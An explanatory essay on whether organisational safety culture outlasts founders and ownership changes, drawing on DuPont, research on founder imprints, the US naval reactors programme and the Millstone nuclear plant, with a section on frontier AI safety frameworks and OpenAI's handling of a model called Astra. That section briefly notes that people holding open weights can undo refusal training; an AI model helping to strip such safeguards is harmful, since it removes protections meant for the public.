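# Does safety culture survive when founders leave and later developers catch up?

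## What it means for safety culture to survive

Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine what an organisation does when safety conflicts with cost, speed or output. The term comes from nuclear power and has spread to other hazardous industries. The habits often begin with a founder or early leader and may or may not last after that person leaves.

It is hard to say which happened at the American chemical company DuPont. E. I. du Pont set up gunpowder mills on the Brandywine River in Delaware in 1802. A notice in his name on the mill door barred employees from any new or rebuilt mill until a member of top management had personally operated it. His family lived beside the works, and his wife was hurt in an explosion there. He led the company until he died in 1834, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts*. Klein, a DuPont engineer, wrote in *Two Centuries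 of Process Safety at DuPont* that safety has remained a core value of the firm ever since.

On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds of highly toxic methyl mercaptan escaped at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, killing three operators and a shift supervisor. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the plant had robust written safety programmes but a culture that did not effectively support them. Neither of the building's rooftop fans was working, although staff had written an "urgent" work order nearly a month before, according to CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). This was the board's third investigation of a fatal DuPont accident in five years, its members noted at CSB's *DuPont Public Meeting* (2015).

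So 180 years after its founder's death, the company still professed his norm, but people at at least one plant did not follow it. The evidence that the norm persisted is better for the years in between. By Klein's figures, DuPont's fatality rate fell from 5.66 per million hours worked in 1910 to 0.09 in 1931. But that fall came after managers created new safety commissions in 1911 and a central safety division in 1915, and Klein dates the modern programme from a 1965 accident in Louisville that killed twelve people. Later managers seem to have rebuilt DuPont's safety culture several times rather than simply inheriting it.

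The question is whether norms of this kind last when founders leave, owners change and staff start rival firms, and whether companies with no tie to the pioneers ever adopt them. Nuclear power, biotechnology and software have each been through some of these changes. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where several leading developers have made public promises about safety and other developers are months behind them.

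### Where the term comes from

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase caught on before people agreed on what it meant. The panel's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined it as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures that, as an overriding priority, nuclear safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance".

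The panel distinguished safety culture from written rules. It argued that good procedures are necessary but not enough if people follow them mechanically. An operator also has to notice what is unusual, stop when a problem arises and tell others about it. Because the panel expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", it added a long list of questions that plants could use to examine themselves.

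Safety culture is also different from safety results, because a plant with a poor culture can run for years without an accident, while bad luck or a bad design can cause one even where the culture is good. The panel thought a plant's safety performance reflects its culture "in the long term", but didn't specify how long that is.

A neutral definition of safety culture works better for tracing change over time than the panel's, which treats it as a good thing that an organisation either has or lacks. In the neutral sense, safety culture is a firm's habitual way of settling conflicts between safety and output. Every firm has one, and it can be good, poor or getting worse.

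### What a firm displays, professes and takes for granted

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described how a founder's preference turns into a habit. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), he divided culture into three levels. Artifacts are what a visitor can see, such as buildings, rituals, organisation charts and published lists of values. Espoused beliefs are what members say they hold. Basic assumptions are what members no longer think to question, and Schein considered them the essence of a culture. In an earlier article, *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, he wrote that a group teaches its assumptions to new members as "the correct way to perceive, think, and feel".

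A norm starts as a leader's proposal to do something a certain way, and at first the group sees it only as what the leader wants. If people try it and it works, they begin to share the leader's belief in it. If it keeps working, they forget that anyone ever had to argue for it. The norm then no longer needs the leader who proposed it, as it probably would if it were still only a professed value.

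Schein held that beliefs turn into assumptions by this route only if people can test them and they keep working. Safety norms are hard to test this way, because a precaution against a rare disaster gives almost no feedback. On most days, nothing would have happened without it. For beliefs that experience cannot test, Schein described a weaker mechanism, in which members confirm the belief by reinforcing one another. If safety norms rely on this mechanism, they depend on who the members are, and a large turnover of staff could undo them without anyone deciding to.

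Some assumptions, however, belong to an occupation rather than a firm. Schein's example is engineering, where deliberately designing something unsafe is inconceivable. An engineer carries that assumption from job to job and through changes of owner. In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, Schein (2014) later doubted whether a whole organisation can have one safety culture, arguing that executives, engineers and operators each bring their own assumptions about what safety requires. If he is right, a norm may survive among operators after executives have abandoned it, or the reverse, and "the company's safety culture" is at best an average of the groups' assumptions.

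### Four tests

Four kinds of change put a founder's norm to the test. They come here roughly in order of how much each one strips away.

When a leader leaves, colleagues, rules and owners mostly stay, but the organisation loses the person who could overrule a production manager. Researchers use the term "founder imprint" for features that were set in an organisation's first years and persist after the people or conditions that produced them are gone.

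A successor firm may take over an existing organisation or its plants by purchase, merger or change of control. The same operators may still run the plants, but different people now set the budgets and bonuses. Safety need not suffer, since the buyer may have better habits than the seller.

When staff leave to start a rival company, they take their habits with them but leave behind the rule book, the safety department and the colleagues who reinforced those habits. They are also not a random sample of the old firm's staff. Someone who quits because the employer is too careless will build a different company from someone who quits because it is too slow.

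A later entrant gains the capability after the pioneers have shown that it can be done, and it may have none of their people. Any safety norm then has to come from outside, through published examples, customers, an industry body or the law. The pioneers will also have run the technology for some time, perhaps without a disaster, which may make their caution look unnecessary.

Success on one test is weak evidence of success on the others. A pioneer that keeps its safety habits for fifty years shows that habits can last inside a firm, but that is little evidence of what newcomers will do. The difference matters more when one careless firm can do very wide damage, because its competitors' good habits then offer little protection.

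### How anyone could tell

Severe accidents are too rare for their rate to be of much use as a measure of safety culture over the periods that matter. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a major accident each year has a 98 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without one. If its habits decayed until the yearly risk was ten times as high, the chance would still be about 82 per cent, so in most cases the record would look the same.

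Minor incidents and rule violations are common enough to count, but the counts depend on people reporting them. The IAEA panel warned managers against punishing errors in a way that encourages staff to conceal them, and praised plants whose staff report even errors with no apparent consequences. Reported errors may therefore rise as a plant improves and fall when its staff are afraid to report them. Injury statistics mostly record everyday accidents and reveal little about the risk of a large toxic release. Schein observed that executives in most US organisations nonetheless measure their care for safety by whether they keep injuries below the industry average and public scandals to a minimum.

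Inspections can catch problems before an accident, depending on what inspectors look for. In 2007 an outside auditor checked La Porte under Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. According to the CSB, the auditor passed the plant's methyl mercaptan detection system simply because it existed. The detectors inside the building sounded only at 25 parts per million, which is fifty times the ceiling that the federal occupational health institute recommends and more than double the legal one. Workers had grown used to the smell and went looking for leaks without breathing protection. The audit covered an artifact, the detection system, but missed the workers' assumption that the smell was normal. Safety awards are no more reliable than such audits. The National Safety Council gave DuPont an award for excellence in 2013, the year before the four deaths.

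A consultant whom Schein knew got closer to what people take for granted by asking groups of workers which rules matter in their job, whether it is ever all right to break one, and why. In one New York case, crews working in manholes on hot days had taken off their safety glasses because the lenses steamed up. This approach depends on candid workers and on access that outsiders seldom get.

Decisions in which safety cost money are probably the best evidence of whether a safety culture has survived, because they show what the company put first. For example, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and added monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the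 activity it watches. But firms choose which of these decisions to announce, and they don't announce that they skipped a precaution to save a week.

Selection also distorts the record as a whole. Company histories come from companies that lasted, so they leave out gunpowder makers destroyed by explosions in 1820. Accident investigators have the opposite bias, because they go where people have died. Klein's paper and the CSB's report could both be accurate without showing what an ordinary DuPont plant was like in 2014. Better studies compare firms before and after a change with similar firms that did not go through it, but few exist.

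### Frontier models, open weights and if-then commitments

In AI, the frontier is the capability level of the best models at a given time. A second-tier developer is one whose best models trail the frontier, usually by months.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a person with the weights may be able to undo that training. Once a developer publishes the weights, its own habits no longer determine how people use the model.

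A safety framework is a developer's written policy stating which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or limits on release. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that helped originate the idea, compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by late 2025. All twelve provide for safeguards on deployed models, some form of oversight, and updates to the policy. Eleven cover protecting model weights from theft. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. The dangers they most often address are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

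Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. According to the Carnegie Endowment piece, part of the appeal is that people can agree on such a rule while disagreeing about how soon the danger will come, since those who think it remote expect to do little beyond testing. For the same reason, a company gives up little when it signs the commitment. Any protections or delays come later, possibly under different leaders.

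In 2026 OpenAI had to act on one such commitment. Its *Preparedness Framework* said that if a model under development reached a "Critical" level of capability, the company would require safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, as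 it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with strengthened protections, described in *Safety overview* (2026).

The condition was met, and the company acted on it at some disadvantage to itself. It is harder to say whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI wrote the threshold and decided when its own model had met it, and the group that oversees the framework consists of OpenAI leaders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audit exists. In Schein's terms, a framework is part of what a company professes. Outsiders who want to know what its staff take for granted still have to rely largely on the company's own announcements.

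## How founders' norms take hold in a firm and how fast they fade

In 2005, thirteen years after Sam Walton died, pictures and quotations of the Walmart founder still hung all over the company's headquarters. According to Lab Manager, an intern named Bednar, who later studied the influence of departed leaders, heard people in meetings say they should do things the way Sam would have. In Schein's terms, the pictures are artifacts and the talk is espoused belief. It is harder to find out whether Walton's preferences still guided decisions when following them cost money.

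### From a founder's preference to a firm's habit

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed the theory behind the founder imprint in 1965. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006), Hannan, Baron and colleagues took from it the claim that founders impose a cultural template on a new firm.

Founders' norms first take hold through hiring. The founder of a small firm often recruits the early staff personally and works beside them, so many are friends, former colleagues or people who think alike. Together they face practical questions for the first time, such as who may stop a job and what happens to someone who stops it unnecessarily. The founder's answers become routines, some written down and others taught by example, and staff notice which choices earn praise or promotion. Once the firm has a few hundred employees, most have never heard these questions debated and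 learn the answers simply as how the firm works.

After that, selection keeps the routine going. People who like the firm's reputation apply, managers pick the ones who seem to fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, explains the economist Eric Van den Steen's argument that a culture can persist this way even as employees come and go. Newcomers arrive with similar beliefs, and shared experience makes those beliefs more alike. Selection can therefore preserve a safety precaution even if its benefits are never visible, as long as people who believe in precautions keep joining.

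Bad habits survive a founder's departure as well as good ones do. After Travis Kalanick stepped down as head of Uber, his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, tried to reform the firm's aggressive culture. A year later, Khosrowshahi admitted that change was coming far more slowly than he had hoped.

Direct evidence of selection is thin. Li and colleagues examined 2,942 changes of chief executive, inferring each executive's dislike of uncertainty from the country of origin of their surname. Firms that scored high on their measure of culture tended to appoint people from more uncertainty-averse backgrounds. After a chief executive died, fell ill or retired, a successor from a very different background was somewhat more likely to leave within three years. But a surname is a poor guide to anyone's values, and the firm's culture score explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in appointees' backgrounds.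 The researchers found a similar pattern among 1.8 million immigrant employees, again assuming that people share the values typical of their country of origin.

Founders' imprints may also fade faster in industries that change quickly. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that national customs persisted where the climate stayed much the same from one generation to the next, and changed sooner where it varied, because inherited habits then suited the present less well. Li and colleagues expect a major technological disruption or a regulatory overhaul to loosen a firm's culture in the same way, but they did not test this analogy.

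### How much of a firm's early culture lasts

Li and colleagues have one of the largest datasets on the question. It covers 6,917 listed companies from 2002 to 2021, or 55,377 firm-years (one firm in one year). They score each firm on the language its executives use when answering investment analysts' questions in earnings calls. The scoring method comes from an earlier study of 200,000 call transcripts, described by UBC Sauder, the business school where Kai Li teaches. Software built a dictionary of words and phrases linked to innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. The more often executives use them, the higher the firm's score. The average score is about 15.

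Each year, the researchers sorted firms into four groups by score and followed each group for a decade. The top group started 14.2 points above the bottom group and was still 8.1 points above it ten years later. Most of the narrowing came in the first few years, as one would expect if part of any single year's score is noise.

They then split the variation in scores between firms, chief executives and calendar years. This required records of who was in charge, which limited the sample to 2,587 larger firms. Their model explained about three-quarters of the variation. Stable differences between firms made up 86 per cent of that explained variation, and differences between chief executives 13 per cent. Most chief executives in the data ran only one firm, which makes it hard to separate the person from the company, so the researchers also looked at 122 firms linked by chief executives who had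 moved from one to another. In that group the firms' share rose to 95 per cent and the executives' fell to 1 per cent, which suggests that executives who change firms end up talking much like their new colleagues.

However, a stable difference between firms need not come from their founders, since it includes the effect of anything that stays the same for twenty years, such as a company's line of business. Better evidence on the early years comes from 1,236 firms that joined the stock market in 2002 or later, because their first scores as listed companies are known. A firm that scored one standard deviation higher in the year it listed scored, on average, 0.452 standard deviations higher afterwards, after adjustment for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics.

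Suppose two such firms are alike in all those other respects, but at listing one has an average score and the other scores a standard deviation, or 6.7 points, higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the second firm starts out ahead of about 84 per cent of firms. The model predicts that it will later be about 3.1 points above the first, nearly half its original lead, which puts it ahead of about 67 per cent. The score at listing predicted later culture better than any other characteristic in the model, but a founder who left behind an exceptional firm could expect it to end up only somewhat better than average.

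Some of this persistence could come from founders who never left. When Li and colleagues dropped the years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, the early score still predicted later ones, but its influence now clearly declined with time. By their coefficients, a ten-point gap between two firms at listing would shrink to 5.1 points after one year, 3.9 after five and 3.4 after ten. They fitted a logarithmic curve, which falls quickly at first and then hardly at all. For one of their simpler models, they calculated that the early score's influence would take more than 22,300 years to disappear, but that figure mostly reflects the choice of a logarithmic curve.

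It is less certain that the founders' absence caused the decline. With founders included, the ten-year figure is 3.7 points instead of 3.4, a difference well within the margin of error. The researchers also looked up founders only for firms that had at some point belonged to the S&P 1500, an index of larger companies, so some founders of smaller firms were probably still at work in the sample meant to exclude them.

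Some evidence suggests that founders matter more than other leaders. Founders whose surnames suggested an uncertainty-averse background started firms with higher culture scores, while the backgrounds of other executives and directors made no detectable difference. In 193 cases where someone from outside the founding team replaced a founder as chief executive, the culture score did not change significantly over the next three years. Li and colleagues suggest that founders may choose successors who share their values. If so, a planned succession is a weak test of whether a norm can outlast a founder, and the norm may be less likely to survive if the firm loses its founder in a boardroom fight.

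### Talk on earnings calls as evidence

Safety is not one of the five values, so a chemical company whose executives talk constantly about innovation and quality would score highly even if its plants were unsafe. The measure also starts only when a firm lists. Among firms with known dates, the mean time from founding to listing was about 18 years and the median was nine. If a founder's norms weaken when a firm first grows beyond the people the founder hired, much of the loss may already have happened by then.

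Executives also choose their words for an audience. Holland and Im (2025), in *Corporate Culture Messaging and National Politics*, found that executives talked more or less about culture on earnings calls depending on how well national politics suited them, and concluded that the shifts were strategic communication. The score therefore comes closest to measuring what Schein called espoused beliefs. DuPont's safety norm was still strong at that level in 2014.

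Li and colleagues checked their results against employees' anonymous Glassdoor reviews. Differences between firms were again stable, but the imprint from the year of listing was much weaker. On earnings calls, 47 per cent of an early gap between two firms carried over to later scores, compared with 11 per cent in the reviews, which was barely distinguishable from zero. A single year of reviews is noisy, and averaging the first three years raised the figure to 34 per cent, but it also raised the earnings-call figure to 65 per cent. By either method, the early culture persisted about half as much, or less, in employees' reviews as in executives' remarks, and the reviews are the more important measure for a safety norm.

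Survivorship bias seems to be a smaller problem here than in company histories. Among 484 firms that had left the stock market for reasons other than a merger, stable differences between firms still accounted for 68 per cent of the explained variation. Li and colleagues also found no significant change in culture around 799 large acquisitions, but they tracked only the buyers, so the result does not cover the acquired plants, where a buyout might change injury rates.

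One of their findings comes close to safety. They followed executives who spent at least three years at one firm and then became chief executive of another, after its previous chief executive died, fell ill or retired. The higher the old firm's culture score, the more the new firm's rating for product safety and quality rose. The effect was small, but it suggests that people carry habits with them, which also matters when staff leave to start their own firm.

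### Replacing the founder or changing the founder's model

Executives can easily keep using the same words, but it is harder to change how a firm hires, keeps and supervises its staff. Researchers on a Stanford project compared the effects of changing these practices with those of replacing the founder. In the mid-1990s they interviewed founders and chief executives at young technology firms in Silicon Valley, typically about six years old. They asked founders whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked current chief executives whether they had one now.

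The researchers sorted the answers by what keeps employees at the firm, how the firm selects them, and who or what controls their work. A "commitment" firm kept employees through a family feeling, hired for cultural fit and relied on colleagues to control one another's work. An "engineering" firm, the most common kind, also relied on colleagues for control but offered interesting work and hired for specific skills. In an "autocracy", people worked for money and the boss oversaw their work.

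Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, had staff turnover figures for 101 of these firms, which on average lost 13 per cent of their employees a year. Turnover was higher where the current model differed from the founder's. Their simplest regression implies that a firm with an unchanged model would lose about 7 per cent of its staff a year, and one that had changed on all three points about 21 per cent. (They reported a difference of only 3.9 points, because they squared the gap between two square roots instead of subtracting one square from the other.)

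The people who left seem to have been mainly long-serving staff. For each element of its model that a firm had changed, the share of its staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher. Baron and colleagues called this analysis exploratory because they had no records of who had left. They also calculated that 43 per cent of an original group remains after six years if turnover is 13 per cent a year, and 16 per cent if it is 26 per cent. A firm can therefore lose, within its first ten years, most of the people who remember why it adopted a rule.

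Replacing the chief executive was also associated with higher turnover. But once the researchers accounted for whether the model had changed, that effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Employees seem to have minded a new way of working more than a new boss. Turnover even appeared to be higher when the first chief executive stayed and changed the model than when a newcomer changed it. Baron and colleagues speculated that a founder who remains in charge constantly reminds employees of the broken understanding.

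They could not date the changes, so some firms may have altered their model because people were already leaving. The later study by Hannan and colleagues avoids this problem by following 154 of the firms from the interviews until 2001. Changing the model before the interview roughly tripled the risk that a firm would later fail, while bringing in an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect. Only 28 of the firms failed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Among 42 firms that later went public, market value grew about 5 per cent a month more slowly at those that had changed their model and kept an insider in charge. Changing the model had no clear effect on a firm's chance of going public.

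Founders' models often did not last, even though changing them is disruptive. Where a founder was still chief executive, 57 per cent of firms had kept the model on all three points. Where someone else had taken over, only 23 per cent had, and 40 per cent had changed it on two or more. Some of that gap may come from the method, since a founder still in charge could be describing the same ideas twice. Even so, the result is much less reassuring than the stable scores on earnings calls. Within about a decade of the firm's founding, the founder's first successor was usually running it on at least partly different ideas.

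Safety norms may follow the same pattern as employment models, though the two are different. If they do, a new leader who drops the founder's precautions will drive out the senior staff most attached to them. A later leader who wants to restore the precautions would then have few people left who know how they worked.

### When a founder dies

A board may remove a founder because the firm is doing badly or because it wants a new direction, and either could change the firm no matter who was in charge. This makes it hard to tell which changes come from losing the founder. To get around this problem, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, studied US start-ups whose founders had died prematurely. The timing of such a death has little to do with the company's plans, so the changes that follow are better evidence of what the founder had contributed.

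Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* describes a test of two opposite ideas. One is that founders hold a firm back because they are attached to the way they built it, so it should change more once they are gone. The other is that founders can get a firm to change because they can bring together the resources it needs. The results favoured the second idea. Start-ups were about 50 per cent less likely to change after losing a founder, especially in a recession or at another uncertain time.

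A later paper by the same two researchers is less encouraging for founders' norms. Kim and Kim's *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention*, a 2026 working paper that uses US Census records and again draws on premature deaths, found that a founder's departure significantly increases staff turnover, which removes people who carry those norms. The effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups, even though an older firm has had more time to replace the founder's personal influence with rules and managers.

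Both findings can be true because a firm can keep doing much the same things while its staff changes. Changing direction takes someone who can persuade people, move money and overrule objections. One of the researchers told Murray, in *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, that founders "take certain capabilities with them" when they go. Without such a person, a firm carries on with its existing plans and routines, but employees who joined for the founder's mission may see less reason to stay.

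For a safety norm, this could mean that people keep using a checklist after they no longer understand the reasons for it. New staff would fill in the form correctly but miss faults it doesn't list, which is the mechanical rule-following that the IAEA's experts warned about. An auditor might see no decline for years. This is an inference, because Kim and Kim measured neither safety nor norms. In a related study, *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) also used premature deaths and found that losing an employee who had joined in the first year reduced a start-up's revenue and employment for at least ten years. Losing someone who had joined later did only slight and temporary damage. They concluded that much of what makes a start-up work as an organisation resides in its earliest employees.

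### How a chief executive reaches the shop floor

Chief executives are rarely present when a worker is about to skip a safety step. To study how their influence reaches the front line, Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016) surveyed top managers, supervisors and more than 2,700 frontline workers in 54 organisations for *Safety in the C-Suite*. When top managers said their chief executive prioritised safety, supervisors tended to say the organisation did too. Workers under those supervisors reported more support for safety, and workers with more support reported fewer injuries. The chief executive's influence on injuries was indirect, passing through managers and supervisors. These are correlations from surveys, and low injury rates may also improve managers' opinions of their chief executive. But the pattern fits the Stanford finding that a change of leader does the most damage when it changes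 how people work.

If this is right, a founder's safety norm should outlast the founder's departure for a while. Supervisors who learned it will keep enforcing it, and a careless successor's influence will take time to reach the workforce. This delay makes decay hard to notice, since the injury rate in a successor's first years may still reflect the founder's supervisors. For the same reason, a good successor may get little credit at first.

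Supervisors cannot keep up a norm indefinitely without support from above, because they rarely control the maintenance budget. The staff who reported the broken fan at La Porte could not get it fixed in time. Supervisors can probably sustain precautions against injuries more easily than precautions against rare disasters, because injuries happen often enough for them to see that a precaution helps. Precautions against rare disasters depend more on who gets hired and promoted after the founder leaves.

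## Nuclear power: when the leader or the owner changes

Two American organisations that ran nuclear reactors lost long-serving leaders in the early 1980s. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the US Navy's reactor programme since the late 1940s, retired in January 1982. Lelan Sillin stepped down in 1983 as chief executive of Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. Officials say no Navy reactor has ever had an accident that harmed people or the environment. Millstone had no reactor accident either, but by April 1996 all three of its reactors were idle, and in June the federal regulator ruled that none could restart without its permission.

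### Rickover's office after Rickover

Much of Rickover's power was personal. According to Williams (2026) in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Congress and the public admired him, but much of the Navy and the defence industry despised him. Williams heads the federal agency that supports the programme alongside the Navy. Rickover served for 63 years and left at 82 only because he had to. His rule was that everything he built should be safe enough that he would be happy to have his own son operate it. A successor without his friends in Congress might have struggled to hold admirals and contractors to that rule.

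The day after Rickover retired, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which gave powers like his to whoever held the office. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, a single director, either a four-star admiral or a civilian, runs both the Navy's and the Department of Energy's parts of the programme for eight years. The director is responsible for naval reactors from design to disposal, and has independent authority to set and enforce safety standards. The order also gave the director a place in the office of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, which Rickover himself never had. Congress kept the order in effect by law in 1984 and made it part of the permanent federal code through further laws in 1999 and 2003, so a later president could not simply cancel it.

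Eight years is a long time in one military post. *Naval Reactors (NR)*, a paper by Krahn, a former engineer in the programme, puts a standard Navy tour at three to four years. Rickover thought nobody could master a nuclear assignment that quickly, so he won extensions for his engineers. Staying in one post ruined their chances of promotion, and some resigned from the Navy to continue the work as civilians. The order's eight-year term spared the director this problem. Six directors have served and left since 1982, staying an average of seven years each. One left after six years, and John Richardson left after three to become Chief of Naval Operations, so the term makes a long stay likely but does not guarantee it.

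The office's responsibility for a reactor from design to disposal probably matters as much as the length of the director's term. A director who saves money on a design cannot leave the repairs to another agency, because the same office must maintain the reactor and eventually dismantle it.

According to Krahn, the programme also kept Rickover's interview process virtually unchanged after he left. Krahn says a candidate normally has three preliminary interviews, mostly technical, with senior officers and civilians from different divisions, who may set a calculus problem or ask about world affairs. The director then interviews the candidate and makes the final decision. Rickover used to seat people in a chair with shortened front legs to see whether they kept their composure while sliding forward.

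By the mid-1960s the programme had stopped recruiting officers from elsewhere in the Navy and took them straight from universities and the Naval Academy. These officers spent six months studying theory and another six operating a working reactor. Engineers at headquarters took a graduate course that ended with designing a reactor that would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core. This resembles the selection that Van den Steen thought could preserve a culture as employees come and go, except that here the organisation did the selecting on purpose. One drawback is that people who have never worked anywhere else may not recognise a bad habit.

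*Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command* (Randall, 2024) reported that by January 2024 the programme had 96 reactors in operation and had accumulated 7,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In July 2026 Williams said the programme's vessels had travelled over 179 million miles with no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment.

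This record is impressive, but it comes from the people who run the programme, and it is weaker evidence about the years since Rickover than it looks. If the Navy has averaged about a hundred reactors since 1982, roughly 4,200 of those reactor-years came after he left. A programme with a true risk of one accident per 1,400 reactor-years would have about a 5 per cent chance of having none in that period. With 96 reactors, the same risk would mean an accident about every 15 years on average. The record therefore makes a severe decline in safety unlikely, but a moderate one could have happened without causing an accident.

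In 2014 Richardson, then the director, told the Associated Press that the Navy was expelling at least 34 sailors for their part in a cheating ring at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. They had shared answers to an exam that qualified people to supervise others on the training reactors. The ring had gone undetected for at least seven years, a serious failure in a programme that relies so heavily on testing. It came to light when a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. The Navy then punished the cheats, whereas at Millstone people who reported problems often suffered for it.

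The office's legal protection may soon matter again. Within the Navy, Naval Reactors belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command. In 2026 the Navy began moving about 70 per cent of that command's functions and workforce to other organisations. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, the effect on the programme is not yet publicly known.

### Northeast Utilities after Sillin

Sillin was nearly a founder of Northeast Utilities. He became its president in 1968, two years after three New England power companies combined to form it, and he committed it to nuclear power. By 1980 nuclear energy supplied almost half of its requirements, according to Belsito and Ingram's company history, *Northeast Utilities*.

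Sillin also had a reputation for taking safety seriously. A transcript held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists him as a director of the inspection body that the country's nuclear operators set up in 1979. In a 1986 report on the industry, after he retired, he criticised utilities that were content merely to meet the regulations. His company's nuclear division had once been among the industry's leading operators, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

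Sillin chose his own successor, which complicates the view that Northeast had a good safety culture until a careful leader left. In 1976 he recruited William Ellis from the consulting firm McKinsey as chief financial officer, and Ellis became president two years later and chief executive in 1983. Li and colleagues suggested that founders may pick successors who share their values. Even if Sillin meant to do that, Northeast soon had a different strategy.

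The pressure to save money also began in Sillin's time. The cost of Millstone's third reactor rose from $400 million to $2.49 billion, and state regulators granted on average only about half of the price increases he asked for. Northeast's shares fell from 120 per cent of book value in 1970 to 65 per cent in 1981. Any successor would have had to look for savings. It is also unclear how Sillin's managers treated employees who complained, because the main official investigation went back only to 1985.

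NRC staff carried out that investigation in 1996, and Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997) reprinted the report. The investigators found some early signs of decline between 1985 and 1988. Managers were slower to look for the root causes of faults, and they did not always respond effectively to employees' concerns. But employees took about as many complaints to the NRC as those at plants with average to good performance. This fits the earlier finding that a chief executive influences the shop floor indirectly, through managers and supervisors. If Millstone's habits did weaken after Sillin left, outsiders took several years to see it.

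By 1991 the warning signs at Millstone were hard to miss. The NRC received about 140 allegations about the site that year, compared with ten or fewer at a typical well-run site. In the company's own reviews, staff reported ineffective leadership, inadequate resources from head office and a lack of safety-minded culture. According to *Nuclear Warriors*, Time's cover story of March 1996, an internal report presented in 1991 to Bernard Fox, who later became chief executive, warned of managers who tolerated wilful breaches of the regulations. The company started an improvement programme. When the NRC sent it a critical report in 1992, it replied that the findings mostly described the past.

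In June 1992 James Taylor, who headed the NRC's staff, wrote to each of the company's trustees about the agency's reservations. Ellis (1992) replied on their behalf, so the board knew of the problem almost four years before the shutdown.

Staff who raised concerns had good reason to worry about their careers. Paul Blanch, whom a leading industry journal had just named engineer of the year, found that some of the third reactor's safety instruments did not work properly. Time reported that he then suffered harassment throughout the company. In May 1993 the NRC fined Northeast $100,000 for discrimination at Millstone. It found that a vice-president had taken part and that more senior officers, including the chief executive, had known but failed to act effectively. According to Time, about two dozen employees claimed that the company had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. According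 to an internal document from 1996, 38 per cent of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

Time reported that Northeast's bonus system also favoured employees who did not raise expensive safety issues and penalised those who reduced output. The company said it had separate bonuses for people who raised safety issues, but George Galatis, an engineer who spent years doing so, never received one.

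Galatis was worried about the cooling pool for the first reactor's spent fuel. At his urging, the company consulted outside specialists, who agreed with him and later warned that losing the main cooling could heat the pool to 216°F (102°C). That was in 1993 or soon after, but the NRC did not identify possible violations in how the plant refuelled the reactor and cooled the pool until the autumn of 1995. Galatis told Time that he would not speak up again.

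The number of allegations fell sharply in 1993, to about 30. The NRC's investigators explained that two employees had made most of the earlier allegations. The company had fired both in 1991 and later settled their legal complaints. A manager who measured safety by the number of complaints might have mistaken the drop for a sign that the plant was recovering.

Northeast shut Millstone's three reactors one after another, as Callan (1998) describes in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, a memo to the NRC's commissioners. The company shut the first for refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC wanted answers about the fuel pool before the reactor restarted. It shut the second in February 1996 because debris could have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system, and the third in March because certain valves did not meet requirements. In June the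 NRC put all three in its worst category, which meant they could restart only if the commissioners approved. Northeast's net income fell from $282.4 million in 1995 to $1.8 million in 1996, partly because of the cost of repairs.

### Whether cost-cutting caused the decline

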